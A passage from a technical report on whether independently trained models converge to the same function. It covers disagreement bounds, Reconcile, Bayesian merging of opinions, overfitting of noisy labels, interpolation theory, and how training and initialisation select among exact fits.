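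If doubling the number of base models would lower the loss from 0.100 to 0.098, two independent stacks disagree by at most 0.008 on average. The result holds for any kind of base model, however it was trained, but the proof assumes the regression weights are optimal for the whole population, not just for a finite sample.

The factor of 4 is the best possible. Eaton and colleagues show this with base models that each equal the target plus noise unrelated to the noise in the others. Take $k=10$, a target with a mean square of 1 and noise with a mean square of 0.1. If the two stacks share no base model, doubling $k$ lowers the loss from about 0.0099 to 0.0050, and the disagreement is about 0.0196, or 3.98 times the drop. The ratio approaches 4 as the noise shrinks.

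Stacks can agree in this way without being accurate. Eaton and colleagues imagine a training process that almost always gives models unrelated to the answers, but occasionally gives a perfect one. Until $k$ is large enough for a perfect model to turn up, all the stacks are about equally bad, the loss curve is flat, and independent stacks agree. Two developers whose stacks matched would be wrong to infer that they had learned the right function.

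### Networks of the same size

The average of two neural networks with $n$ hidden units generally needs more than $n$ units. But $2n$ are enough. Run the two networks side by side on the same input and have the output unit take half of each result. Suppose that two ReLU networks each come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss that any network with $n$ hidden units can reach, $R(\mathrm{NN}_n)$. Then

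$$d_{\mathrm{sq}}(f,g)\le 4\big(R(\mathrm{NN}_n)-R(\mathrm{NN}_{2n})+\varepsilon\big).$$

The two networks can have completely different weights, or even connect their units differently. They can also be trained on different examples, as long as both reach a low loss on the same data distribution. In these respects the theorem goes further than Betker's claim.

The same argument works for regression trees, which predict by comparing inputs with a series of thresholds. Attaching a copy of one tree to every leaf of another gives a tree that computes their average and has at most twice the depth. Gradient boosting builds a weighted sum by adding one small model at a time, and the average of two such sums is another weighted sum of small models. Eaton and colleagues show that disagreement between boosted models after $k$ steps falls in proportion to $1/k$, apart from an added term for errors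 in choosing the small models.

Since losses can't fall below zero, the curve has to flatten somewhere. If losses lie between 0 and 1, at most $1/\alpha$ doublings in size can each lower the loss by more than $\alpha$, so at some size up to $2^{1/\alpha}$, doubling lowers it by $\alpha$ or less. For $\alpha=0.01$, that size could be as large as about $10^{30}$ units, too large for the guarantee to be useful. Eaton and colleagues expect much better in practice, because experiments usually find that loss falls as a power law, $R(\mathrm{NN}_n)\approx R^*+c\,n^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ typically between 0.05 and 0.5 for large networks. The bound on disagreement then also falls like $n^{-\gamma}$, so halving it takes a network four times as large if $\gamma=0.5$ and about a million times as large if $\gamma=0.05$.

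A slow curve helps here because doubling the size gains little. At $\gamma=0.05$, doubling removes only about 3.4% of the loss above $R^*$. So if $R^*$ is the lowest loss any function could reach, the midpoint bound is about 29 times tighter than the bound that compares each model with the optimal predictor. Networks can therefore be far from optimal and still close to each other. Eaton and colleagues suggest that this may help explain the agreement that researchers have measured among large language models.

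### What the bound assumes

All of this depends on both models having a population loss close to the best in their class. Eaton and colleagues assume this and do not prove that training achieves it. Zero training error doesn't guarantee it. The zigzag from the start of the report fits every example exactly but has a population loss of $\tfrac13$, while the straight line has a loss of 0. Their average has a loss of $\tfrac1{12}$, and the midpoint identity correctly gives a disagreement of $\tfrac13$. The zigzag isn't a counterexample to the theorem, because its loss is far above that of the best network of its size.

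A test set would expose the zigzag, but it can't reveal $R(\mathrm{NN}_n)$, the lowest loss among all networks with $n$ units connected in any way, because training might stop at a much higher loss. Eaton and colleagues recommend doubling the size repeatedly, measuring the loss on held-out data, and picking a size at which the curve is flat. This is sensible, but the measured curve might be flat only because training failed to make use of the larger network.

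Averaging the outputs of two trained networks is a useful check because it gives a network twice the size without further training. If the average does clearly better than both, then either the true curve isn't flat or training stopped well short of the best loss for that size. In both cases, the theorem gives no reason to expect close agreement. A developer who already has both models can measure their disagreement directly, without labels. The theorem can give a reason to expect agreement before the second model is trained.

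The results extend to other losses that are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards by at least some fixed amount $\mu$ in every direction. For networks, the bound becomes $\tfrac{8}{\mu}\big(R(\mathrm{NN}_n)-R(\mathrm{NN}_{2n})+\varepsilon\big)$. Log loss meets this condition for yes-or-no answers, with $\mu=1$. It does not with three or more possible answers, because it depends only on the probability the model gave to the answer that occurred, not on how the model divided the rest. The same proof then limits how far two models can differ on the probability of the answer that occurs, but not on the probability of every alternative. This limitation matters for language models, which have tens of thousands of possible next tokens.

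### Using a disagreement to improve a model

By the midpoint identity, the average of two equally accurate models that disagree is better than either, so they can't both be optimal. Roth and colleagues show how to find where at least one of them is wrong. They study yes-or-no outcomes that happen only once, such as whether a particular person will die within a year. Nobody can observe that person's probability, but researchers can use data to measure how often the outcome occurs in a large group.

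Suppose two models, $f$ and $g$, differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on a share $\alpha$ of the population. These people fall into two groups, those to whom $f$ gives the higher probability and those to whom $g$ does, and at least one group makes up $\alpha/2$ or more of the population. In that group, the models' average predictions differ by more than $\varepsilon$, so at least one model's average must differ from the actual frequency of the outcome by at least $\varepsilon/2$. Shifting all of that model's predictions for the group by this gap, $\Delta$, so that their average matches the actual frequency lowers its squared loss by exactly the group's share of the population times $\Delta^2$, which is at least $\alpha\varepsilon^2/8$.

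For example, suppose one model predicts 30% and another predicts 10% for a tenth of the population, and the actual rate in that group is 12%. Lowering the first model's predictions for this group by 18 percentage points reduces its loss by $0.1\times0.18^2=0.00324$ and leaves the two models 2 points apart.

The procedure, called Reconcile, repeats this until the models differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on less than a share $\alpha$ of the population. Each repair lowers a loss that can't go below zero, so the process has to stop. With a small allowance for rounding, the number of repairs is at most $16/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ times the sum of the two starting losses. The procedure needs data that neither model saw in training, in an amount proportional to $1/(\alpha^3\varepsilon^2)$ up to logarithmic factors, so halving $\alpha$ takes about eight times as much data. These bounds don't depend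 on the size or complexity of the models.

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, wrote the first implementation of Reconcile and tested it on five standard datasets about people and communities, including records of criminal defendants, incomes and credit. They built pairs of models with similar accuracy but conflicting predictions. Reconcile converged quickly, and the models in each pair ended up almost identical in all their predictions.

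Roth and colleagues conclude that if two equally accurate models disagree substantially, at least one of them can be improved. They explain that such pairs still occur in practice because developers search within a restricted class, such as decision trees of limited depth or networks with a particular architecture, and the improved model need not belong to that class. Reconciliation is therefore weaker support for the convergence claim than it might seem, because the agreement comes from an extra step after training, and the two models may disagree substantially before that step.

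Models that agree can still be wrong. Roth and colleagues compare a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain with one in which God chose the rainy days at random before the start of time, so that each day's probability is really 0 or 1. No record of the weather could distinguish the two. Reconcile stops when the models agree, which may be long before they are right. It also doesn't guarantee agreement about any given individual, because the models may still differ on a few people. Roth and colleagues propose devoting more human effort to those cases, which is feasible because there are few of them.

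### Bayesians who start from different priors

In the arguments above, models agree because their losses are close to optimal. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a different kind of agreement theorem, about Bayesians. A Bayesian starts with a prior, here a probability distribution over all possible sequences of observations, and predicts by conditioning on the observations so far. Two Bayesians with different priors who see the same data resemble two training procedures with different inductive biases.

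Let $P$ and $Q$ be the two priors. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines $Q$ as absolutely continuous with respect to $P$ if every event with probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$. If this condition holds, then with probability 1 under $Q$, the total variation distance between the two Bayesians' predictions for the entire future goes to zero. If it holds in both directions, both Bayesians expect this to happen.

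QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* gives a proof based on the ratio of the probabilities that $Q$ and $P$ assigned to the data so far. Under the condition, this ratio converges to a finite value above zero. Any later value equals the current one times the ratio of the two predictions for the observations in between. Once the ratio has nearly stopped changing, that factor must be close to 1, so the predictions nearly match.

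In the lecture's main example, two people watch a coin. One initially gives heads a probability of 11% and the other 89%, but neither rules out any range of biases. After 600 flips of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, their forecasts for the next flip are about 1 percentage point apart. Their predictions for the entire future are still 0.23 apart in total variation, down from 0.99. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't cover this coin, because both people gave probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 65%, so the proof that their predictions merge uses another theorem. Blackwell–Dubins also gives no rate, and merging can be slow. When QuantEcon drew 80 coins from the first person's prior, the average distance was 0.49 after 500 flips and 0.30 after 2,000.

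The condition on priors is essential. In the LessWrong post *understanding the merging of opinions with increasing*, Ann is certain that a coin lands heads two-thirds of the time, and Bob is certain that it is fair. No number of flips will change either prediction. Each person gives probability 1 to a long-run frequency that the other considers impossible. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) cites a result that merging occurs only if the condition holds, and *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is essentially necessary.

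Two priors meet the condition if both give positive weight to every hypothesis on the same countable list. If the list includes the process that really generates the data, both Bayesians' predictions also approach the truth. *Discrete MDL* proves this convergence to the truth for a method somewhat closer to ordinary training, which picks one hypothesis by balancing a short description against a good fit, instead of averaging over all of them. But as the LessWrong post points out, there is generally no prior broad enough to satisfy the condition against every other prior. Developers also can't check the condition for real networks, because they don't write down the prior, if there is one, that an architecture and an optimiser amount to.

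Even when the guarantee holds, it is relative to a prior. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) notes that, on the Bayesian reading, the theorem is about what one forecaster believes will happen. The paper replaces this belief with a test, an explicit betting strategy that succeeds against at least one of two forecasters unless their predictions converge. The idea is similar to reconciliation, but with money in place of squared loss.

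Also, only the predictions merge, not the explanations behind them. In an example from a comment on the LessWrong post, Charlie reports coin flips to Alice and Bob, and every report is "heads". Either the coin always lands heads, or it is fair and Charlie reports only the heads. Alice starts out thinking the first explanation is twice as likely as the second, and Bob thinks the reverse. Both explanations fit every report equally well, so Alice and Bob never move closer to agreeing on which is true. The commenter presents this as a failure of merging, but Alice and Bob do come to agree about what Charlie will report next. They would disagree about the chance of heads on a flip they watched themselves, a kind of input their data never covered.

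### Why labels can differ when probabilities nearly match

Many applications use only the label, not the probability. Two models can then give opposite labels even though their probabilities nearly match, as with the earlier "cat" probabilities of 51% and 49%. How often this happens depends on how many inputs are near-ties.

Suppose that a model answers yes when its probability is above ½. If two models give different labels, at least one of them is on the other side of ½ from the true probability $m(x)$, and so differs from $m(x)$ by at least $|m(x)-\tfrac12|$. A model with an excess squared loss of $\varepsilon$ can be more than $t$ away from $m$ on at most a share $\varepsilon/t^2$ of inputs. Therefore, for any margin $t$,

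$$d_{\mathrm{lab}}(f,g)\le\Pr\big[|m(x)-\tfrac12|\le t\big]+\frac{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}{t^2}.$$

If each model has an excess loss of 0.0001, which corresponds to a typical error of 1 percentage point, and $t=0.1$, the fraction is 2%. If the true probability is between 40% and 60% on only 3% of inputs, the labels differ on at most 5%. But if the true probability is 50% on every input, the labels can differ on all of them, however small the excess losses are.

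These differences barely affect accuracy. If the true probability is 51%, choosing the less likely label lowers expected accuracy on that input by only 2 percentage points. Two classifiers could disagree on a tenth of all inputs and, if all of those were 51–49 cases, differ in overall accuracy by at most 0.2 points. This is consistent with the disagreements that experimenters find among equally accurate classifiers.

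When labels lead to decisions, one remedy is to reconcile the decisions too. Behzad and colleagues describe how Du and others extended Reconcile to make the models agree on the best action for each individual as well as on the probabilities.

If two language models always choose the most likely next token, a tiny difference in their probabilities can make them choose different tokens when two are nearly tied. Their later predictions are then based on different text, so the rest of what they generate can differ too.

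## What fitting noisy labels exactly does to agreement

A model that fits every example exactly may be far from optimal if some of the labels are wrong. Suppose someone flips a random tenth of the labels in a yes-or-no dataset. The best predictor still gives the true label everywhere, so its training error is about 10%. A model with zero training error has to give the wrong label on every flipped example. Under log loss it also has to be certain of that label. As *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) points out, if each input appears once with one noisy label, the loss is lowest when the model gives that label a probability of 1, even if its true probability is only 0.1. (Similarly, an image generator that minimises its training loss exactly can produce only its training images.)

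All models that fit the noisy labels exactly memorise the same amount of noise. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, proves that this amount is the number of examples times the entropy of a label given its input. That entropy is about 0.47 bits if 10% of labels are flipped. Agreement between the models depends on how much each wrong label affects their predictions on nearby inputs, which differs from model to model.

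### The nearest-neighbour example

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new input the label of the closest training example, so it always has zero training error. Suppose a share $p$ of the training labels is flipped at random. In a large sample, the example closest to almost any input has the same true label as that input, so the classifier is wrong only if that example's label was flipped, which happens for a share $p$ of inputs.

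Now train two such classifiers on independent samples. For any input they consult different examples, whose flips are independent, and they disagree when exactly one of the two labels is flipped:

$$d_{\mathrm{lab}}(f,g)\to p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p).$$

With $p=0.1$ the disagreement is 18%. More data brings the nearest example closer but doesn't make its label more reliable, so the disagreement never goes away. Nikolaou gives the general formula, $2\,\mathbb E[\eta(x)(1-\eta(x))]$, where $\eta(x)$ is the probability that an input $x$ is labeled "yes". This quantity is also the classifier's limiting error on noisy test labels. Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that this error is at most twice the lowest possible error.

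Taking a majority vote of the $k$ nearest examples quickly reduces the disagreement. At $p=0.1$, it falls to about 5.4% for $k=3$ and 1.7% for $k=5$. It goes to zero if $k$ grows with the sample size but at a slower rate. However, when the vote overrides a wrong label in the training data, the classifier no longer fits that label.

### Different learners on the same noisy sample

In the convergence claim, both developers train on the same examples, including the same mistakes. Two nearest-neighbour classifiers trained on this data agree on every input if they measure distance the same way. Nikolaou notes that changing only the random seed can't show how much a deterministic method like this depends on its training sample.

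If the two classifiers measure distance differently, for instance by giving different weights to parts of a picture, they will use different examples for some share $s$ of inputs. They disagree on $2p(1-p)$ of those inputs, or $2sp(1-p)$ of all inputs. At $p=0.1$ and $s=\tfrac12$, the overall disagreement is 9%. More data generally doesn't reduce $s$, because the arrangement of examples around an input is much the same at every scale.

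Suppose the inputs lie on a line and each recorded answer is numerical, equal to a smooth function of the input plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. One model copies the nearest answer, and the other joins neighbouring points with straight lines. At a fraction $t<\tfrac12$ of the way from an answer $y_1$ to the next answer $y_2$, the first model returns $y_1$ and the second returns $(1-t)y_1+ty_2$. In a large sample the true values at neighbouring points are nearly equal, so the expected squared difference between the models is about $2\sigma^2t^2$, which averages $\sigma^2/6$ over the gap. For two nearest-neighbour models trained on independent samples, the expected squared difference would be about $2\sigma^2$. Sharing the sample removes most of the disagreement here, but the remaining $\sigma^2/6$ doesn't shrink with more data.

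### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by what happens to their population loss as the dataset grows. It also covers methods that don't fit the training data exactly.

| Regime | Loss as the data grow | Examples | Two models from independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Approaches the lowest possible | Kernel regression with a penalty on roughness; early-stopped networks | Disagreement goes to zero |
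| Tempered | Settles above the lowest possible, but stays finite (regression) or better than chance (classification) | Nearest neighbour; straight-line interpolation; networks trained to zero error | Disagreement persists unless the models make the same errors |
| Catastrophic | Grows without limit, or ends at chance | Gaussian kernel interpolation; a polynomial through every point | No guarantee |

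The entry for benign methods follows from the earlier bounds on near-optimal predictors, except that labels can still differ on exact ties.

For tempered methods, the excess squared loss is the variance of the predictions across training samples plus the squared error of the average prediction. The squared difference between two models trained on independent samples is, on average, twice that variance, so if the average prediction is right, it is exactly twice their excess loss. Nikolaou proves a similar result for yes-or-no labels. If the most frequent prediction for each input is the best one, the disagreement is at least as large as the excess error. But if the excess comes from the average prediction being wrong, the models can agree by making the same mistake.

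Mallinar and colleagues work out which regime a kernel method falls into from the kernel's eigenvalues, which describe how readily it fits finer and finer patterns. If the $i$-th eigenvalue shrinks like $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$, interpolation has a limiting loss of $\alpha\sigma^2$, so its excess loss is $(\alpha-1)\sigma^2$. For the Laplace kernel, $e^{-\|x-x'\|/w}$, in $d$ dimensions, the excess loss is $\sigma^2/d$. The Gaussian kernel had the fastest guaranteed convergence on error-free data, but its eigenvalues shrink faster than any power of $i$, and with noisy labels its loss grows without limit.

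These formulas come from approximations borrowed from statistical physics, and the constants aren't always right. In one dimension, Laplace interpolation approaches straight-line interpolation, whose excess loss is $\tfrac23\sigma^2$, not $\sigma^2$. Still, different constants have a direct consequence for agreement. By the triangle inequality, two models with excess losses $a$ and $b$ satisfy

$$d_{\mathrm{sq}}(f,g)\ge(\sqrt a-\sqrt b)^2,$$

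whether or not they share a sample. A nearest-neighbour model has an excess loss of $\sigma^2$, and the formula gives the Laplace kernel $\sigma^2/4$ in four dimensions. If that is right, the two must stay at least $\sigma^2/4$ apart on the same data.

### Exact fits that reach the optimal predictor

Some rules fit every noisy answer and still approach the optimal predictor. Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov (2018), in *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?*, study a weighted average of the answers within a distance $h$ of the input:

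$$f_n(x)=\frac{\sum_i w_i(x)\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i(x)},\qquad w_i(x)=\|x-x_i\|^{-a}\ \text{ if }\ \|x-x_i\|\le h,\ \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

As $x$ approaches an example, that example's weight goes to infinity, so the rule returns the recorded answer there. Elsewhere it averages over many examples, so their noise largely cancels.

The theorem assumes that the noise has mean zero and bounded variance, and that the density of inputs lies between two positive constants wherever inputs occur. The optimal predictor may change by at most $L\|x-x'\|^\beta$ between inputs $x$ and $x'$, with $0<\beta\le1$. (A second theorem goes up to $\beta=2$ if the density is smooth too.) The exponent $a$ has to be between 0 and $d/2$, which stops single nearby examples from dominating the average too often. About $nh^d$ examples lie within reach, so the noise contributes an error of order $\sigma^2/(nh^d)$, while using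 answers from up to $h$ away contributes at most $L^2h^{2\beta}$. Setting $h=n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$ balances the two, and the excess loss falls like

$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

No method, whether or not it fits the data exactly, can improve on this rate for all functions of that smoothness. Two developers using different values of $a$ and independent samples would therefore converge on the same function. But with ten inputs and $\beta=1$, the rate is $n^{-1/6}$, so halving the bound requires 64 times as much data.

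The survey *Deep learning* (2021) describes the fitted function as a smooth estimate with small spikes at the data points. In a one-dimensional illustration from *Fit without fear* (2021), the function is far from optimal at most of the examples but close to optimal for most inputs between them. The spikes take up a vanishing share of the input region, so they hardly affect the average disagreement between models.

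### Smooth fits that stay away from it

Noise also undermines the slope bound, $2Lh$, on the difference between two exact fits. Suppose two neighbouring examples on a line are a distance $\delta$ apart and have answers 0 and 1. Any function that fits both has a slope of at least $1/\delta$ somewhere, so $L$ is at least $1/\delta$. The fill distance $h$ is at least $\delta/2$, so $2Lh$ is at least 1. With noisy labels, such pairs still occur however dense the examples become.

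Several theorems show that this is more than a weakness of the bound. *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* (2018) assumes a smooth target and noise of $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. In any fixed odd dimension, the squared distance between the smallest-norm fit and the target stays above a positive constant with high probability. The result holds for every kernel width at once, so choosing the width after seeing the data doesn't help. According to *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (Yang, 2025), Buchholz extended this in 2022 to every fixed dimension $d$ and to Sobolev kernels with between $d/2$ and $3d/4$ orders of smoothness. *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) covers more kernels, again with widths adapted to the data.

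Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, no longer require the fit to have exactly the smallest norm. They measure roughness by the $p$-th powers of derivatives up to order $k$, with $k$ between $d/p$ and $1.5d/p$, and allow any exact fit whose norm is within a factor $\gamma$ of the smallest. The input density must lie between positive constants, extreme answers must be rare, and some optimal predictor must belong to the space. The excess loss then stays above

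$$C\gamma^{-pd/(kp-d)},$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on the number of examples. For three inputs, $p=2$ and $k=2$, the exponent is $-6$, so allowing twice the smallest norm lowers the guaranteed excess loss by a factor of 64 but doesn't remove it.

In the proof, the error comes from a fixed fraction of the examples that are both noisy and well separated from the others. Because the function's roughness is limited, it must stay wrong in a ball around each of these examples, with a radius comparable to the spacing between examples. Each ball covers on the order of $1/n$ of the region, and there are on the order of $n$ balls, so together they cover a share that doesn't shrink as $n$ grows.

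So the convergence that Ehring and colleagues proved for error-free data can fail with noise, even for targets inside the kernel's own family. Checking whether the norm stays bounded doesn't help either. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) shows that with a fixed kernel, the norm needed to fit the noise is typically at least of order $\sqrt n$, however simple the target is.

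Belkin and colleagues' result doesn't contradict these theorems, because their rule doesn't need to have nearly the smallest norm in a fixed space. Karhadkar and colleagues cite work by Haas and others (2023) that also makes kernel interpolation approach the target, using a smooth kernel plus a spike that narrows as the data grow. According to Karhadkar and colleagues, *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) shows that changing the exponent of a singular weighting rule can make its overfitting benign, tempered or catastrophic.

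### Results for neural networks

Park and colleagues prove that gradient training can produce a smooth function with spikes. They study networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, inputs spread evenly over a sphere of fixed dimension, and bounded labels. A small and vanishing fraction of the units start with ordinary random weights. The others each respond at first only within a tiny cap of the sphere, much smaller than the spacing between examples. During training, the ordinary units learn a smooth estimate and the local units form spikes that fit the remaining error. The width grows polynomially with the number of examples $n$, and the training time grows roughly as $n^3$. Both the training loss and the excess loss go to zero, so two such networks would converge to each other even with different seeds and samples. However, the theorem depends on this unusual initialisation and doesn't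 cover standard ones.

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) avoid assumptions about the optimiser by drawing a network at random from all weight settings that fit the data. Suppose a small network can represent the target, and an adversary corrupts a share $\varepsilon$ of the answers by a bounded amount. Given enough depth and data, the random network misses the target by more than a set tolerance on at most a share of about $W\varepsilon$ of inputs, where $W$ is its width, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a width of 1,000, the bound is informative only if fewer than one answer in 1,000 is corrupted. Because it is an upper limit, it doesn't show that the noise does lasting harm.

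*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves tempered overfitting for deep networks with threshold units and binary weights, both for the smallest network that fits the data and for a typical random one. When 10% of the labels are flipped, fitting them takes roughly 0.47 weights per example, which matches the 0.47 bits of noise per example that any exact fit has to store.

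The effect of overfitting also depends on the input dimension and the choice of loss. Karhadkar and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Kornowski and others about two-layer networks trained on examples that all have the same true label, with some labels randomly flipped. Overfitting is benign if the number of input coordinates is at least of order $n^2\log n$, which is about seven million for 1,000 examples, but tempered in one dimension. They also cite Joshi and others (2023), who found that overfitting in smallest-norm networks with one input is tempered under absolute error but catastrophic under squared error. Whether two such fits look close may therefore depend on how disagreement is measured.

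### Networks that reproduce the noise at test time

Experiments suggest that ordinary image classifiers behave more like nearest neighbours than like smooth functions with spikes. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, relabelled CIFAR-10 as animals and objects, then flipped the label of each training cat to "object" with probability 30%. Cats are a tenth of the images, so this made only 3% of all labels wrong. They trained a WideResNet, a convolutional network, to zero training error on the 50,000 images. It classified roughly 30% of the test cats as objects, and its predictions for other animals were largely unaffected, although no training label identified an animal as a cat.

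Another experiment used all ten classes. Each image had a 50% chance of keeping its label, and 20% and 30% chances of getting the labels of two other classes. The network's confusions on test images closely matched this pattern. Decision trees and kernel methods gave similar results on other datasets.

How much two separately trained networks agree depends on whether they mislabel the same cats. If each mislabelled an independent 30% of cats, they would disagree on 42% of them. If they always mislabelled the same cats, they wouldn't disagree at all. Nakkiran and Bansal report preliminary evidence that the label given to a single image does vary across networks trained on fresh samples, at about the rate of the noise.

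They also conjectured that two classifiers trained on separate samples agree with each other about as often as each agrees with the test labels. The nearest-neighbour example fits this, because its disagreement rate and its error rate on noisy labels are both 18%. They found the same approximate match for residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and for decision trees on 92 smaller tasks. But random forests and other ensembles did not reproduce the noise in the same way and came much closer to the optimal predictor.

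Nikolaou explains the difference with an artificial task in which 15% of labels are wrong on average. With 4,096 training examples, two nearest-neighbour classifiers disagreed on 30% of inputs and had a test error of 27%. Two random forests also fitted their noisy labels almost perfectly, but disagreed on only 1.4% of inputs and had a test error of 15.4%. As a benign method approaches the optimal predictor, the disagreement between its models goes to zero while their test error stays at the level of the noise.

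Mallinar and colleagues tested whether larger samples would remove the effect in networks. They trained Wide ResNets to zero error on two-class and ten-class CIFAR-10, varying the amount of label noise and increasing the sample size. The test errors settled at levels that rose with the noise. Across their classification experiments, the error on clean test labels approached the share of flipped training labels, as it does for nearest neighbours. A three-layer network with ten-dimensional inputs failed to learn that the correct label was always the same. The datasets were all moderate in size, so the results suggest tempered overfitting at larger scales but can't establish it.

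### Stopping before the model fits the noise

Early stopping, which ends training before the model fits everything, can remove much of this disagreement. Mallinar and colleagues trained Wide ResNets to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 in photographs of house numbers, with some training labels flipped. As the sample grew, test error approached zero when they stopped training at the best point, but settled at a level roughly proportional to the noise when they trained to zero training error. In a regression experiment, test loss came close to its minimum early on, then rose once training loss fell below the variance of the noise.

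*Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (2021) proves that the predicted probabilities of wide, shallow ReLU networks trained with early stopping approach the true ones in mean square, so two such networks must approach each other. A fixed penalty on roughness does the same for kernel regression when the target belongs to the kernel's family. Nakkiran and Bansal found that the labels predicted by a Gaussian kernel classifier for handwritten digits reproduced less of the noise on both training and test images as they strengthened the penalty.

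Another remedy is to train several classifiers on independent training sets and take a majority vote. If each classifier departs from the most frequent prediction for an input 10% of the time, a bound by Nikolaou implies that a vote of 25 departs from it less than 0.04% of the time. Two such votes would disagree on less than 0.1% of inputs, compared with 18% for two single classifiers. But each vote needs 25 training sets, and voting can't correct the prediction for an input that most of the classifiers get wrong.

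The length of training can affect probabilities more than labels. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) studies linear classifiers with enough weights to separate the training classes perfectly. Their probabilities approach the true ones if training stops early. If training continues, the weights keep growing and push the probabilities towards 0 and 1, so the population log loss grows without limit, though the labels may still approach the best possible accuracy. Two classifiers trained that long could give the same label on most inputs, but where their labels differed, their probabilities would be almost 1 apart.

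## How training selects one function among many that fit

Even without wrong labels to memorise, a large network can fit its training data in an enormous number of ways. Each example with a numerical answer gives one equation for the weights, $f_w(x_i)=y_i$. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves that when a network has $P$ weights and $n$ training examples, with $P>n$, the weight settings with zero training error, if any exist, generically form a smooth surface of dimension $P-n$. The proof requires smooth hidden units, so it covers smoothed versions of ReLU but not ReLU itself. With smoothed ReLU units, such settings always exist if the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples. If a network with 1.65 million weights had to return one exact number for each of 50,000 images, its zero-error surface would have about 1.6 million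 dimensions.

"Generically" means that exceptions can occur, but a tiny change in the answers removes them. For example, the model $f(x)=abx$ has two weights, $a$ and $b$. If its only training example is at $x=1$ and the answer there is 1, the weight pairs that fit form the smooth curve $ab=1$. If the answer is 0, they form two lines that cross at the origin, but changing the answer to 0.001 gives a smooth curve again.

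Many different weight settings can give the same function. In the model $f(x)=abx$, every point on the curve $ab=1$ gives $f(x)=x$. By contrast, if $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ must equal 5 at $x=(1,2)$, the weights that fit form the line $w_1+2w_2=5$, and each point on that line gives a different function. Classifiers have even more freedom, because the correct label only has to score highest. This requirement is an inequality, so the weights that satisfy it usually form a region with all $P$ dimensions.

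### Steering ordinary training to a bad fit

The standard training method is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from a small batch of examples at each step. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019) showed that SGD can reach fits that generalise badly if it starts from poorly chosen weights.

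In one experiment, researchers made several copies of each CIFAR-10 training image, blanked out random pixels, gave every copy a random label and trained a ResNet18 (an 18-layer convolutional network) to fit them. They then trained the same network on the original images with the correct labels. This network and one that started from ordinary random weights both reached 100% training accuracy, but the first scored 56.0% on the test set and the second scored 84.8%. The two networks must therefore disagree on at least 28.8% of the test images.

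Three common additions to SGD reduced the damage. Weight decay penalises large weights, momentum carries part of each step over into the next, and data augmentation adds randomly cropped and flipped images. The table gives average test accuracies over five runs, all with training accuracy of at least 99.99%.

| Training method | Random start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
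| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Plain SGD hardly moved the weights from the bad start. They travelled about 21% of the length of the final weight vector, compared with 95% from a random start. With all three additions, they travelled more than 12 times the final vector's length. The start may still have mattered despite the matching scores in the last row, since two classifiers with 95.3% accuracy can disagree on up to 9.3% of images.

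Developers would not normally begin with random labels, but the experiment shows that an expressive architecture, an exact fit and a standard optimiser are not enough to determine the function, even approximately.

### The fit closest to the starting point

In a linear model, we can work out exactly which fit gradient descent selects. Let $f(x)=w\cdot x$ and let the loss be half the sum of squared errors. Each step is

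$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\sum_i (w\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Every step adds some combination of the training inputs, so the weights never move in a direction perpendicular to all of them. Suppose training starts at $w_0$ and converges to a fit $w^*$. Any other fit $v$ gives the same answers on the examples, so $v-w^*$ is perpendicular to every training input and therefore to $w^*-w_0$. By Pythagoras,

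$$\|v-w_0\|^2=\|v-w^*\|^2+\|w^*-w_0\|^2.$$

So $w^*$ is closer to the starting point than any other fit. If training starts at zero, $w^*$ is the unique fit with the smallest norm.

Suppose gradient descent trains a linear model with two weights on a single example, $x=(1,2)$ with answer 5. The weights can only move along $(1,2)$. If they start at $(0,0)$, they stop at $(1,2)$, since $1\cdot1+2\cdot2=5$. If they start at $(2,-1)$, the model also predicts 0 at first, so training again adds $(1,2)$ and the weights stop at $(3,1)$. Both models fit the example exactly, but at the new input $(1,0)$ one predicts 1 and the other 3. A second example whose input isn't a multiple of the first would determine both weights, and the starting point would no longer matter.

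Weight decay also removes the effect of the starting weights, because it shrinks the weights in every direction, including those the data don't constrain. If we add the penalty $0.025\|w\|^2$ to the loss, training from either starting point leads to about $(0.99,1.98)$, although the model then predicts 4.95 instead of 5 on its only training example.

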